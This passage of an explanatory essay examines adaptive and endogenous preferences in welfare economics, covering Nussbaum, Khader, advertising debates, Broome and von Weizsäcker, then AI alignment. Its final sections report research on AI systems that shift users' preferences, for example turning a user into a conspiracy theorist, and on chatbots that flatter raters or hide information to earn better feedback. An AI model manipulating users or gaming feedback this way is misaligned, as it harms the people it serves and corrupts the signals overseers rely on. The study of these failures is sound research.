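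This seems the better reading of Vasanti's case. Nussbaum herself hesitates to call Vasanti's willingness to put up with abuse a preference. The Pareto principle compares two specified options, and Vasanti's decision to stay reveals only how she ranked her marriage against destitution. She would presumably choose the same home without beatings over the home with them.

But Baber defends informed preferences. The women of Andhra Pradesh did not think their conditions were unhealthy, so they might have been truly indifferent if offered a tap before the programme. Actual-preference Pareto would have to count that indifference, but informed-preference Pareto would not. Informed-preference Pareto would also count the girls' loss if they would have chosen to go to school after learning that a place was open to them.

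### Is adaptation itself the problem?

When preferences adapt, the change is often harmless. A man who is too short to play professional basketball may come to prefer coaching, and it would be strange to disregard that preference. Some philosophers therefore trust an adapted preference if the person endorses it after reflection. This test works for the coach, but less well for Friedman's obedient wife, whose endorsement of her obedience might have the same cause as the obedience itself.

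Dorsey (2018) argues more generally, in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring*, that if the preferences in the usual examples are problematic, it can't be because they are adaptive. He takes no position on whether they are problematic. Suppose neither of two sisters wants to learn to read. One used to want to but gave up when the school turned her away, while the other was never interested. If being unable to read is bad for both of them, the first sister's disappointment can't be what makes it bad.

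*The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* replies that some adapted preferences do involve a distinctive mistake, in which people change the meaning of the reasons behind their preferences. For example, a man might want "a good job", meaning an interesting one. After several rejections, he decides that his dull job is good because it is close to home, and doesn't notice that he has changed what he means by "good". This would be a flaw in his reasoning, but it would not show that the dull job is worse for him than the alternatives.

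Adaptation can still make a preference weaker evidence of what is good for someone. The fox would have called the out-of-reach grapes sour however they tasted, so his opinion is not evidence of their taste. Similarly, if the first sister would have lost interest in any opportunity that the school denied her, her lack of interest is weak evidence about whether reading would be good for her. An evaluator who accepts Dorsey's conclusion may therefore still need other evidence to find out whether reading would be better for the sister.

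### Khader on judgement and paternalism

Critics often accuse people who make such judgements of paternalism. The Pomona College notes describe the capabilities approach as paternalistic in at least one sense, and Nussbaum reports that feminists who criticise deprived women's preferences are often called "totalitarian and antidemocratic". She replies that she aims to make people able to do things, whether or not they choose to do them. A woman with enough food, for example, may still decide to fast. Nussbaum also argues that fear and tradition can weaken people's wish for basic freedoms, so refusing to question existing preferences may serve democracy badly.

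Khader answers the charge by giving deprived people a larger part in the judgement. According to a review of her book *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she holds that they fail to want what is good for them only in some parts of their lives. A woman might accept that her husband eats first, for example, while secretly saving money for her daughter's schooling. An evaluator who dismissed everything she wanted would miss the good judgement she already shows.

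Khader also identifies three mistakes that outsiders make. They may assume that a choice among bad options reveals what someone really wants, as Baber thinks Nussbaum does. They may overlook that a person has had to give up one good to protect another. For example, a woman who has unprotected sex with her husband despite the danger of HIV may be accepting that risk because she could lose her income and her physical safety if she refused. Outsiders may also mistake an unfamiliar way of life for a deprived one.

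Outside observers can easily misjudge whether someone's preferences are adaptive. The survey *Adaptive Preferences* asked members of the public about a woman who endures domestic violence and found that they often attributed adaptive attitudes to her. This shows how readily observers reach that conclusion, but not how often it is correct.

Khader therefore recommends that aid workers discuss with people what a flourishing life would involve before trying to change anything. The two groups start with a vague idea of flourishing and work out the details together. If the women of Andhra Pradesh came to want the tap through such a discussion, preference-Pareto would support it and nobody would have to overrule them. Khader admits that some people may still not want to flourish after the discussion, and that these cases are difficult for her theory.

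Whether the charge of paternalism holds also depends on what an evaluator plans to do. Installing a tap leaves the women free to keep using their old water source, but banning that source would need a further argument, just as forcing the town of smokers to stop would. Khader thinks that when people are choosing rationally under bad conditions, outsiders should change only the conditions. A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews asks why we should then call these people's preferences adaptive at all, since there may be nothing wrong with those preferences. This objection gives evaluators a reason to look at which options people lack before trying to correct what they want.

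### When happiness adapts too

Welfare-Pareto avoids these difficulties only if the measure of wellbeing does not also adapt to deprivation. Suppose every woman in the Andhra Pradesh village rates her satisfaction with life out of ten, and an evaluator scores her health. The figures below are invented, but the lower satisfaction reflects the discontent Nussbaum observed after the programme.

| | Satisfaction of each woman | Health of each woman |
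|---|---|---|
| Before the programme | 6 | 3 |
| After the programme | 5 | 6 |

Welfare-Pareto ranks life before the programme higher if wellbeing is life satisfaction, since each woman's score was higher then, but ranks life afterwards higher if wellbeing is health. Preference-Pareto based on the women's present preferences also favours life afterwards, because they would not go back. An evaluator who measures satisfaction instead of preferences because preferences adapt could therefore reach a worse answer.

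The figures could have at least two explanations. Perhaps the women felt better before, when they expected less. Or perhaps they felt no better but compared themselves only with their neighbours, and so rated a hard life six out of ten. A hedonist can treat the second case as a measurement error and look for a better way to measure how people feel. She can't do the same in the first case, because on her theory low expectations made the women's lives go better in that respect.

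Nussbaum opens her discussion with a story by Rabindranath Tagore that illustrates the first possibility. The filth in the women's quarters of a house upsets a doctor, who assumes that it causes constant pain. The wife who lives there writes that she rarely thought of it as painful, because people who think little of themselves do not see neglect as unjust. A hedonist could still say that she would have been happier in clean rooms among people who cared for her. But if she had soon got used to these too, her measured happiness might not have risen much for long.

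Measures such as nutrition and literacy do not rise just because someone has learned to expect less. But an evaluator must still decide which of them matter, and adaptation can affect that decision too. Robeyns points out that if a deprived group draws up its own list of important capabilities, it may leave out the ones its members think they can never have.

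## Which preferences count when the decision changes them?

Ordinary policies can change what people want, as deprivation does, usually without anyone intending it. Suppose every resident of a town drives and opposes a plan to close the main street to cars. A year after the closure, they all enjoy walking and nobody wants the cars back. Preference-Pareto ranks the open street higher if the evaluator consults the residents before the closure, and the closed street higher if she consults them a year after it.

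The usual form of the Pareto principle assumes that people's preferences stay the same whichever option society picks. Preferences are "endogenous" when they depend on the policy or outcome they are used to judge. In *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*, von Weizsäcker (2013) compares using such preferences as a standard to measuring a table with a rod whose length depends on the table. He believes this difficulty explains why economists have kept assuming fixed preferences for so long.

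### Before and after

People's earlier preferences are the ones they have under the present arrangement, and their later preferences are the ones they would have after getting used to a new policy. An evaluator can apply the Pareto principle to either set or require the two sets to agree. The table gives an example of each possible combination. In each example, all the residents agree with one another at any given time.

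| Policy | Earlier preferences | Later preferences | Pareto by earlier | Pareto by later | Pareto by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build a swimming pool | Everyone wants it | A year of swimming makes everyone keener | Pool | Pool | Pool |
| Hold loud concerts in the square every night | Everyone finds the town dull and wants them | A year of noise gives everyone a new love of quiet | Concerts | No concerts | No ranking |
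| Close the main street to cars | Everyone opposes it | Everyone has come to enjoy walking | Keep it open | Close it | No ranking |
| Replace the park with a car park | Everyone opposes it | Everyone drives more, but still wants the park back | Park | Park | Park |

The residents knew how loud the concerts would be, so they have not discovered a mistake. Their tastes have changed.

If only earlier preferences count, what a town should do depends heavily on its starting point. A town that allows cars on its main street should keep allowing them, while a similar town whose street has always been car-free should keep it that way. If only later preferences count, the first town should close its street to cars, because residents would come to prefer walking. Once they did, the town should reopen the street, because they would come to like driving again. This rule also favours any policy that makes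 people approve of it.

Requiring both sets of preferences to agree avoids these reversals. The rule treats each person's earlier and later selves as separate members of the group. Researchers have also proposed it for AI systems that can change what their users want. But the rule leaves the street and the concerts unranked, and many large changes are probably like the street, since people often dislike an unfamiliar way of living until they try it.

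### Dixit and Norman on advertising

Companies advertise partly to change what people want, so an economist who asks whether there is too much advertising must decide whether to judge it by the tastes people had before the advertising or by those they had afterwards. Dixit and Norman (1976), in *Advertising and Welfare*, measured everyone's gains and losses both ways. They considered advertising that raises prices and found that, in a wide range of plausible circumstances, the market produces too much of it by either standard, even counting the advertiser's profits as a benefit.

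Suppose a company makes soap for $4 a bar and sells 60 bars at $10 each. A $100 campaign allows it to sell 70 bars at $11. Before the campaign, the most anyone would pay for the nth bar is 16 − n/10 dollars. Afterwards, it is 18 − n/10 dollars.

| | By earlier tastes | By later tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Value to buyers of the ten extra bars | +$95 | +$115 |
| Extra money that buyers spend | −$170 | −$170 |
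| Buyers' gain or loss | −$75 | −$55 |
| Company's extra profit after paying for the campaign | +$30 | +$30 |
| Total | −$45 | −$25 |

The company runs the campaign because it makes $30, but it would lose money without the extra $60 it gets by charging a dollar more for each of the 60 bars that people were already buying. The buyers of those bars lose the same $60.

Although the campaign causes an overall loss, neither version of the Pareto principle ranks cancelling it above running it, because cancelling would leave the company worse off. But if the buyers paid the company $40 to cancel, the company would be $10 better off than with the campaign. The buyers would be $35 better off by their earlier tastes and $15 better off by their later ones. Both versions would then favour cancelling.

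Some cases can be judged without measuring tastes. Steedman (2011), in *Advertising, Welfare Economics and Ethics*, describes sellers who use some of their own goods to make buyers want the rest more. Suppose fruit growers start with 100 apples and villagers with 100 loaves, and without advertising each group would end up with 50 of each. Instead, the growers use six apples for advertising, and the villagers become so fond of apples that they trade 55 loaves for 42 of them. The villagers now have 42 apples and 45 loaves, so they are worse off by any tastes that favour more food over less.

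Steedman also asks whether earlier and later preferences always deserve equal weight. If an advertisement corrects a false belief, it is hard to see why the earlier, uninformed preference should be able to block a ranking.

### Is advertising something people want?

The main objection to Dixit and Norman came from Fisher and McGowan (1979), in a comment also titled *Advertising and Welfare*. They argued that the calculation leaves out any effect of the advertising on people's utility. In the soap example, buyers are willing to pay $2 more per bar after the campaign, which comes to $120 on the original 60 bars. If the campaign has given the soap a prestige that people enjoy, the $120 is a real benefit, and a loss of $25 becomes a gain of $95.

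According to *Advertising and Consumer Welfare* (Alston, Chalfant and Piggott, 1997), Dixit and Norman replied that the real question is whether people have preferences about advertising itself or whether advertising merely shifts their preferences over goods. *A Simple Theory of Advertising as a Good or Bad* (Becker and Murphy, 1993) takes the first view. It treats an advertisement and the product it promotes as complements, goods that make each other more valuable, like bread and butter. On this view people's underlying tastes never change, so nobody has to choose whether to judge advertising by earlier or later tastes. Whether there is too much advertising then depends on factors such as its effect on consumers' utility, the amount of competition and what happens to prices.

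Shapiro (1980), in *Advertising and Welfare*, another comment on the original paper, raises a different problem, which occurs with more than one buyer. Suppose Karl buys the last bar of soap for $10 because it is worth $10.50 to him, while Ines would pay only $8. After an advertising campaign, the bar is worth $15 to Ines, the price rises to $11, and she buys it instead of Karl. This change is a gain of $4.50 by the buyers' later tastes but a loss of $2.50 by their earlier ones, so the two standards no longer agree. Dixit and Norman miss the gain because they assume that the original allocation among buyers was already efficient according to their later tastes.

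Shapiro's objection limits the result, whereas Fisher and McGowan's could overturn it. But a higher willingness to pay does not show that people benefit from advertising. They may pay more because they enjoy the soap's new prestige, or only because the campaign made them want soap more than other things.

### Causes and objects of preference

Broome (1993), in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, explains why these two possibilities need different treatment. Suppose people care more about comfort and less about excitement as they get older. An economist could describe this with a utility formula that includes age, and its value might rise as a person ages. This would not mean that the person likes getting older, because the formula represents preferences that age helps cause, not preferences about age.

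The mistake is harder to notice when the thing that changes people's preferences is also one of the things they are choosing. In another of Broome's examples, comfort is addictive. A person who has 60 units of comfort prefers 60 of comfort and 40 of excitement, written (60, 40), to (40, 60). Someone who has 40 units of comfort has the opposite preference. The mistake here would be to score each option by the preferences a person would have under it, then choose the option with the higher score.

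Let a be the comfort the person has, divided by 100, and let c and e be the comfort and excitement in a given option. One formula for the person's tastes is a log c + (1 − a) log e. Dividing it by a or by 1 − a gives other formulas for the same tastes, because all three formulas rank the options in the same order for any fixed a. The scores below use natural logarithms.

| Formula | Score of (60, 40) | Score of (40, 60) |
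|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.93 | 3.93 |
| Divided by a | 6.55 | 9.83 |
| Divided by 1 − a | 9.83 | 6.55 |

The options tie under one formula, and each scores higher under one of the other formulas. Nothing about the person changes from one formula to the next, so we cannot tell from the scores which option is better for them.

Broome finds this error in a 1978 paper by the economist Menahem Yaari, which applied a Pareto condition to a single person over time. Yaari assumed that one sequence of consumption is better for her than another if it raises her utility at some time and never lowers it. Suppose she drinks two glasses of whisky and eats two slices of bread today, and that each glass she drank yesterday makes her want whisky more. If she drank w glasses yesterday, one formula for today's tastes gives her a utility of 2w + 2. Drinking two glasses yesterday instead of one raises it from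 4 to 6. Another formula represents the same tastes equally well but gives her a utility of 2 + 2/w, which falls from 4 to 3. The result of applying Yaari's condition therefore depends on which formula the economist uses. Broome notes that Yaari avoided the mistake in a later paper.

The before-and-after test avoids this mistake because it compares both options by one fixed set of tastes and then by the other. The $120 in the soap example is more doubtful. It is calculated by subtracting a value based on earlier tastes from one based on later tastes, which makes sense only if people have preferences about the advertising itself. Broome allows that a cause of preference can also be an object of preference, so Becker and Murphy may be right about some advertisements. But an economist needs more evidence of this than the increase in sales that the advertisements caused.

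### Von Weizsäcker's improvement paths

Von Weizsäcker thinks welfare economics can survive changing tastes if they change in a particular way. He calls preferences adaptive if they meet the following condition:

If a person prefers y to x when she is used to x, she still prefers y to x once she is used to y.

Someone in Berlin who would rather live in Paris will therefore still prefer Paris after moving there. The condition allows tastes to shift towards whatever a person has, as in Elster's sour grapes, without classing the shift as a defect. Fixed preferences also satisfy the condition.

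If everyone's preferences are adaptive, the concerts example is impossible, since nobody who wanted a change would turn against it after getting used to it. Pareto by earlier preferences and Pareto by both then support exactly the same changes. The closed street example is still possible, with people preferring whichever arrangement they are used to. Von Weizsäcker asks whether they could move from one arrangement to the other in smaller steps, each of which they would prefer at the time, rather than concluding that a town should always stay as it is. He calls such a series of steps an improving sequence.

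In a simple version of one of his examples, Petra eats rice and potatoes, and gives more weight to whichever she is used to eating. When she is used to r kilos of rice and p kilos of potatoes a year, she prefers R kilos of rice and P kilos of potatoes to that diet if r/R + p/P is less than 2.

| Change in rice and potatoes | r/R + p/P | Does Petra prefer the change? |
|---|---|---|
| From (20, 20) to (40, 13) | 2.04 | No |
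| From (20, 20) to (28, 16) | 1.96 | Yes |
| From (28, 16) to (40, 13) | 1.93 | Yes |
| From (40, 13) to (20, 20) | 2.65 | No |

Petra would refuse to go straight from (20, 20) to (40, 13), but she would accept both steps if she had time to get used to the first. No series of steps she prefers, however long, could then take her back to (20, 20). When two positive numbers add up to less than 2, their product is less than 1, so each step she accepts must increase the amount of rice multiplied by the amount of potatoes. This figure rises from 400 to 448 and then to 520, and it would have to fall for her to return to the start.

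Von Weizsäcker's first theorem extends this result to adaptive preferences in general. Its proof is long, but he gives a short one for a special case. Let U(x; q) be a person's happiness with x when she has tastes q, and let q₀, q₁ and q₂ be the tastes she has when she is used to x₀, x₁ and x₂. Assume that she is happiest with anything once she is used to it. Then for an improving sequence from x₀ to x₁ to x₂:

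U(x₀; q₀) < U(x₁; q₀) ≤ U(x₁; q₁) < U(x₂; q₁) ≤ U(x₂; q₂)

Each strict inequality represents a change she prefers, and each weak inequality represents the effect of getting used to that change. The last number is higher than the first, so x₂ cannot be the same as x₀.

The general theorem does not assume that happiness is measurable, but it needs other conditions. Preferences must be continuous, people must prefer more of everything, and a technical condition called regularity limits how the preferences a person has at different times can differ. Without such conditions, even adaptive preferences can go round in a circle. Suppose there are only three options:

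| Used to | Ranking, from best to worst |
|---|---|
| A | B, A, C |
| B | C, B, A |
| C | A, C, B |

Someone who starts with A would move to B, then to C, then back to A. Yet her preferences are adaptive, because after each move she still prefers her new position to the one she just left.

The second theorem is a converse to the first. Suppose improving sequences never return to the start, and what a person eventually buys at given prices does not depend on her initial tastes. Then her preferences must be adaptive, and there is a single ranking, V, that does not change with her tastes and places y above x exactly when an improving sequence leads from x to y. For Petra, V ranks bundles by the amount of rice multiplied by the amount of potatoes.

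### Tastes that shift the other way

Cycles arise easily when people tend to want whatever they are not used to. Suppose Nadia lives on the coast and longs for the mountains. She pays $100 to move there, but a year later she longs for the sea and pays another $100 to move back. She preferred each move when she made it, yet she is back where she started with $200 less. Von Weizsäcker (2005), in *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences*, calls such tastes "anti-adaptive".

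Someone who likes variety and wants fish after several days of meat may have fixed preferences about what to eat over a month, and the apparent cycle disappears if an economist looks at the whole month. Nadia's case is harder to explain this way if she always hopes that her next move will be her last.

Von Weizsäcker concludes that welfare economics is possible with changing tastes if and only if those tastes are adaptive. The ranking V can then serve many of the purposes that fixed preferences serve in the standard theory. V also explains what people buy in the long run, so economists can estimate it from people's behaviour and use it in cost-benefit analysis. He believes that tastes are generally adaptive, and points to research on how consumers form habits. For example, the kings of Prussia had to pressure their subjects into eating potatoes, but the subjects later preferred them to other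 staple foods.

The potato example also shows a limit of the theory. If people refused potatoes at first and there was no intermediate step they would accept, then no improving sequence led to the new diet, and V would not rank it above the old one even though everyone came to prefer it.

### Does a higher place in the ranking mean a better life?

A ranking that avoids the absurdity of cycles may still not be a ranking of wellbeing. If Petra's two goods were cigarettes and fruit, and her tastes adapted to them in the same way, the calculations would be identical. She would move from 20 packets of cigarettes and 20 kilos of fruit to 40 packets and 13 kilos, preferring each step. V would rise from 400 to 520, although the change would probably be bad for her.

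Von Weizsäcker connects the ranking to people's own judgements through what he calls the improvement axiom, which states that people would choose an improving sequence over staying where they are, even knowing that their tastes will change, as long as they expect not to return to where they began. He considers this a weak assumption, and it is plausible for rising incomes. But someone might reasonably refuse a first cigarette because she expects to want a second, even if she would enjoy both. Even if the axiom is true, it describes what people would choose, so it cannot show that what they prefer is better for their wellbeing.

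The numbers in the short proof stand for happiness, and the proof assumes that happiness can be compared across different tastes. A hedonist could accept that Petra's life had improved if she really became happier at each step. But an economist who knows only Petra's preferences cannot make that comparison, and von Weizsäcker himself writes in the 2005 paper that utilities under different tastes are not comparable. Without the assumption of comparability, V shows only where a person could get to by changes she would accept along the way.

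### Preferences about which preferences to have

People can also care about how their tastes change. In *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, Voorhoeve distinguishes a person's limited preferences, which rank situations while her tastes stay the same, from her extended preferences, which rank combinations of situations and tastes. He argues that a preference theory of welfare should use extended preferences. Being committed to a friend or a cause involves wanting to go on caring about that friend or cause, and a theory that ignored this would miss much of what matters to people.

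In Voorhoeve's example, Paul is a struggling artist who could become a successful banker and acquire a banker's tastes. Each column below uses one set of preferences to score combinations of situation and tastes, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A score of 0.8 means that Paul, with those preferences, would be indifferent between that combination and a gamble with an 80 per cent chance of the best and a 20 per cent chance of the worst.

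| Life | By Paul's artist's preferences | By Paul's banker's preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Struggling artist with an artist's tastes | 0.8 | Lower than 1 |
| Successful banker with a banker's tastes | 0.3 | 1 |

If an evaluator judges each life by the preferences Paul would have in it, becoming a banker raises his welfare from 0.8 to 1. This method ignores his present wish to remain someone who loves art. It is also open to Broome's objection, because the two scores come from different sets of preferences. If the evaluator instead judges both lives by Paul's present preferences, becoming a banker lowers his welfare to 0.3. But this method judges his life as a banker by values he would no longer hold.

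Averaging the two sets of preferences does not solve the problem. Suppose Paul has an artist's preferences for 30 years and then a banker's for 10. If the evaluator weights each set by how long he holds it, evening classes in art appreciation might count as good for him throughout his years as a banker, even if he sees no value in them.

These difficulties do not arise every time someone's tastes change. Voorhoeve describes a hedonist who plans a birthday dinner at a fish restaurant but has come to prefer steak by the time of her birthday. She always wants whatever gives her the most pleasure, so her extended preferences stay the same and an evaluator can use them to judge both dinners. Paul has no such constant standard. Voorhoeve also assumes that coercion, oppression and damage to Paul's reasoning play no part in the change, since any of these might discredit his later view.

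If everyone in a town were like Paul, they would all oppose the change beforehand and favour it afterwards, as the residents did with the closed street. But those residents might not have minded learning to enjoy walking. Paul objects to becoming the sort of person who would approve of his new life, so his later approval does little to answer his earlier objection.

Voorhoeve suggests judging welfare by a list of goods that people with different values can all recognise, such as health, leisure, wealth, family life and success in one's main projects. Critics usually object that a common list with common weights cannot fully respect each person's view of her own good. He replies that when those views change, no measure based on preferences can fully respect them either. His list also includes whatever helps people keep or develop the tastes they want to have. A policy that made it harder for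 Paul to go on caring about art would therefore be worse for him in that respect, even if he later stopped minding.

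## Manipulated preferences and AI systems

When the town closed its main street, residents' tastes changed although nobody was trying to change them. But sometimes the person who creates a preference also profits from it. Suppose a company wants to sell water filters to a village. It could publish laboratory results on how much lead the filter removes, pay for chemistry lessons so that villagers learn to test their water themselves, or invent a story about a child who died from drinking the water. If everyone comes to prefer buying the filters, preference-Pareto ranks buying them higher, whichever method the company used.

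### Persuasion, education and manipulation

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, describes persuasion as giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject, and manipulation as avoiding that process by deceiving them. On this account, publishing honest laboratory results is persuasion and inventing the child is manipulation.

Manipulation may also include some influence without lies, such as flattering a lonely customer until she buys. Colburn's idea of covert influence covers part of this wider category, namely preferences that depend on people not knowing why they have them. A villager who found out that the company had invented the child would probably lose interest in the filter. If she found out that the company had published its results to increase sales, she could still check the results. But the idea doesn't cover all flattery, which can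 work even on people who know they are being flattered.

Education is harder to classify, because pupils often can't judge the reasons for learning something until they have learned it. Good teaching plausibly differs from manipulation because it leaves people better able to assess reasons, including the teacher's. After the chemistry lessons, for example, the villagers could discover that the filter doesn't work.

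Whether the origin of a preference disqualifies it depends on why preferences count. If they count as evidence of wellbeing, their origin affects how good the evidence is. Suppose there is an even chance that the filter works. A villager who has seen the laboratory results would want it 90 per cent of the time if it works and 20 per cent of the time if it doesn't. If she wants it, the chance that it works rises to 82 per cent. A villager who has instead heard the story about the child would want it 90 per cent of the time either way, so her preference leaves the chance at 50 per cent. By the inheritance argument, the chance stays at 50 per cent even if everyone else has heard the same story and wants the filter too.

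On the authority ground, the invented story matters because a lie can invalidate the villagers' agreement. On a preference theory of wellbeing, the origin of a preference doesn't matter in itself. A theory that counts only informed preferences would exclude those that depend on the lie, but it would still count a new taste that survived learning all the facts, however the person had acquired it.

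### Galbraith and Hayek

In *The Affluent Society* (1958), the economist John Kenneth Galbraith argued that producing goods in rich countries creates much of the demand for them, partly through advertising and partly because people want what their neighbours have. He called this the "dependence effect". He reasoned that satisfying a want is a poor reason to produce goods if their manufacturers created the want. Higher output may therefore not raise welfare, and Galbraith thought rich societies should spend more on neglected public services.

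Friedrich Hayek replied in *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"* (1961) that people learn their wants from others, apart from a few basic needs such as food and shelter. Nobody would feel a need for novels if nobody had written any, but this doesn't make literature unimportant. Hayek also argued that a producer can influence people's tastes but not determine them, because many other producers and parts of people's lives also influence those tastes.

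Hayek is right that a want can be learned and still be worth satisfying, but not all learned wants are equally good evidence of wellbeing. A reader who comes to love novels can compare them with other ways of spending an evening, and can stop reading. The villagers who want the filter because of the invented child are relying on a story that the company would have told whether or not the filter worked. So a narrower version of Galbraith's argument still holds: if a seller can produce approval for a product whatever its quality, that approval can't be used to defend the product.

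### Training on approval

This problem arises for AI systems when developers train them on the reactions of people the systems influence. Companies often train recommender systems, which choose what to show on a website, to increase clicks and other signs of engagement. Chatbot developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to give answers like the preferred ones.

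Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, analyse what happens when an AI system can change people's preferences. A reward function gives each action a score, and standard methods assume that a person's reward function stays the same. Carroll and colleagues let it depend on the person's "cognitive state", which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions, so a person may score the same action differently in different states. Each action by the system can change both this state and the outside world.

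In one of their examples, Alice asks an AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore those instructions and order fast food. The assistant's designers have to decide which request should count. The choice is harder if the assistant could have changed her mind, for instance by soothing her worries about her health.

Their main example is simpler. At each step, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which makes him a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which returns him to his original state. Showing him the theories scores −100 by his original preferences and +100 by the preferences he has as a conspiracy theorist. The table gives the totals over ten steps, assuming that doing nothing always scores 0.

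| Policy | By the preferences Bob has at each step | By his original preferences | By his later preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never show the theories | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always show the theories | +800 | −1,000 | +1,000 |

In the column for the preferences Bob has at each step, only the first step is negative. He dislikes that step, but by the second his preferences have changed and he scores it at +100. The total over n steps is 100(n − 2), which is positive from the third step onwards. A system that maximises the reward Bob feels at each moment will therefore turn him into a conspiracy theorist, even though he was originally against it.

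Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two possible cognitive states and no way back from the second. If the best average reward is higher after the change to the second state than without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always cause the change, because the gain continues indefinitely and outweighs any one-time loss.

The total of 800 does not show that the theories are good for Bob, because it adds scores from two sets of preferences, the mistake that Broome found in Yaari's paper. If we subtract 150 from every score he gives as a conspiracy theorist, his later preferences still rank the two actions in the same order, but showing him the theories never gives the higher total, because every step has a negative score. The example is still worrying because a recommender system that learns from clicks adds up whatever numbers it receives, even if the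 total doesn't measure anyone's good.

### A veto for every possible self

Carroll and colleagues propose a more cautious test, which they call unambiguous desirability. Let V(p, c) be the total score that a person in cognitive state c would expect from policy p. A policy p is unambiguously desirable if:

V(p, c) ≥ V(inaction, c) for every cognitive state c that the person could reach.

The test resembles the before-and-after test from the previous section, but it covers every self the person could become instead of only two. All of these selves must consider the policy at least as good as having the system do nothing. Showing Bob the conspiracy theories fails because his original self objects. His later approval can't make up for that objection, so manufacturing approval doesn't help the system pass.

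But the manipulated self can also veto a policy. Suppose a system can answer Bob's questions about vaccines accurately, which he values at +50. If he were a conspiracy theorist, he would think the answers were propaganda and value them at −1. The policy of answering accurately therefore fails, even though it might keep him from becoming a conspiracy theorist. A self counts if any policy could produce it, so Bob can lose a useful service because a self he never becomes would object to it.

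The number of vetoes also grows with the system's power to influence people. Suppose each possible self has a 99 per cent chance of accepting some helpful policy, and their objections are independent. The chance that none of them objects is about 37 per cent with 100 possible selves and 0.7 per cent with 500. A system that could give Bob almost any set of preferences might be allowed to do almost nothing, even if it never used this power.

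Doing nothing always passes, because the test requires only that every self rank a policy at least as high as doing nothing. Carroll and colleagues therefore also require the policy to be Pareto efficient among those that pass, with each possible self counted as a separate person. They call the combined test ParetoUD. It selects a helpful policy if one passes, but in the conspiracy example only doing nothing does. They suggest that if no action is unambiguously good, developers may need to ask whether they should build the system at all.

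### Eight objectives and their faults

Carroll and colleagues compare ParetoUD with seven other objectives. They find that each of the eight either can lead to undesirable influence or is so cautious that it often rules out useful actions.

| Objective | Preferences used to score each step | Main faults |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at that step | Favours changing people so that they give higher scores |
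| Final reward | Those the person has at the end | Ignores every earlier objection to the influence |
| Initial reward | Those the person has at the start | Can trap people in old preferences or make them miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the system | Gives up on helping people improve their preferences, and can still cause harmful influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those the person has at that step, provided the system leaves the course of their preferences unchanged | Often permits only inaction |
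| Myopic reward | Those the person has at that step, with no planning ahead | Makes systems less capable and can still reward harmful influence |
| Privileged reward | One set chosen as correct | Someone must decide which set is correct |
| ParetoUD | Every set the person could have | Often permits only inaction |

An objective based on people's initial preferences can still reward changing their preferences later. If Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist, this objective keeps him one, and if he later changes his mind by chance, it favours changing him back. It can also lead people away from their initial preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. A system that follows this ambition encourages him to write. Once he is a poet, he hates the life and scores it at −10 per step, but the system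 keeps encouraging him because his original self would have wanted it to.

Planning only one step ahead keeps an AI system from planning to change people's preferences gradually. It does not prevent clickbait, which attracts more clicks today but makes users trust the site's recommendations less tomorrow. A system that planned further ahead would take that loss of trust into account. Carroll and colleagues conclude that neither a longer nor a shorter planning horizon is a general solution.

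They compare these objectives with current methods. Recommender systems that learn from clicks come closest to real-time reward. Human feedback on chatbots resembles final reward, because people judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have influenced them. A chatbot can therefore get a better rating by flattering the people who rate it or hiding information from them.

The examples show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would fail in practice. Carroll and colleagues also assume that designers know how people would score actions in every possible state, which no designer does. They point out that this assumption strengthens their conclusion, since choosing between objectives is difficult even with perfect knowledge.

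The same numbers can describe a good change. Suppose a girl hates reading, and each lesson scores −100 by the preferences she starts with. After one lesson she loves it, and each further lesson scores +100. Her table would be identical to Bob's, but most people would approve of a tutor who persisted. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that a different story can make the same influence seem desirable, so an evaluator cannot determine which changes are legitimate from the scores alone. The girl's case supports Hayek's point about learned wants, and any rule that protects Bob based only on the scores would also take away her lessons.

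An evaluator could treat Bob and the girl differently because the conspiracy theories are false. Under informed-preference Pareto, Bob's later approval would then not count, while the girl's still might. This helps in cases that involve false beliefs, but not in Derek's, because he made no factual mistake.

### Replies

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) treats the result about ParetoUD as evidence that protecting people against every possible change of preference makes alignment trivial, unless designers add a standard for evaluating those changes. This is a fair criticism of ParetoUD as a complete theory, and Carroll and colleagues largely agree with it. They describe a choice between adding value only in unambiguous cases, which favours inaction, and making difficult judgements about which influences are acceptable.

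Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, propose aligning each AI system with standards suited to its social role, such as general-purpose assistant, instead of with preferences. They would have the people affected negotiate those standards. They argue that it is unclear what aligning a system with someone's preferences means once those preferences change or conflict, and they warn that people's combined stated preferences may not reflect their welfare.

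Under this proposal, designers could forbid an assistant from spreading conspiracy theories without first deciding which version of Bob has the right preferences. A good assistant does not mislead the person it works for, just as a good doctor does not frighten patients into unnecessary operations. The standards for a tutor could allow more influence, since changing what pupils enjoy is part of teaching.

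But the standards still depend on agreement. If people negotiate them after years of using systems that have influenced their views, they might approve of flattery because they have grown used to it. Tan and colleagues could require reasons for each standard as well as agreement on it, but those reasons would then provide some of the justification that unanimity was supposed to provide.

### Do people prefer answers that serve them worse?

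Recent experiments test parts of this account on real users, and several concern "sycophancy", the tendency of chatbots to agree with or flatter people too much. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than human advisers did. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from an online forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had judged all the writers to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of cases on average.

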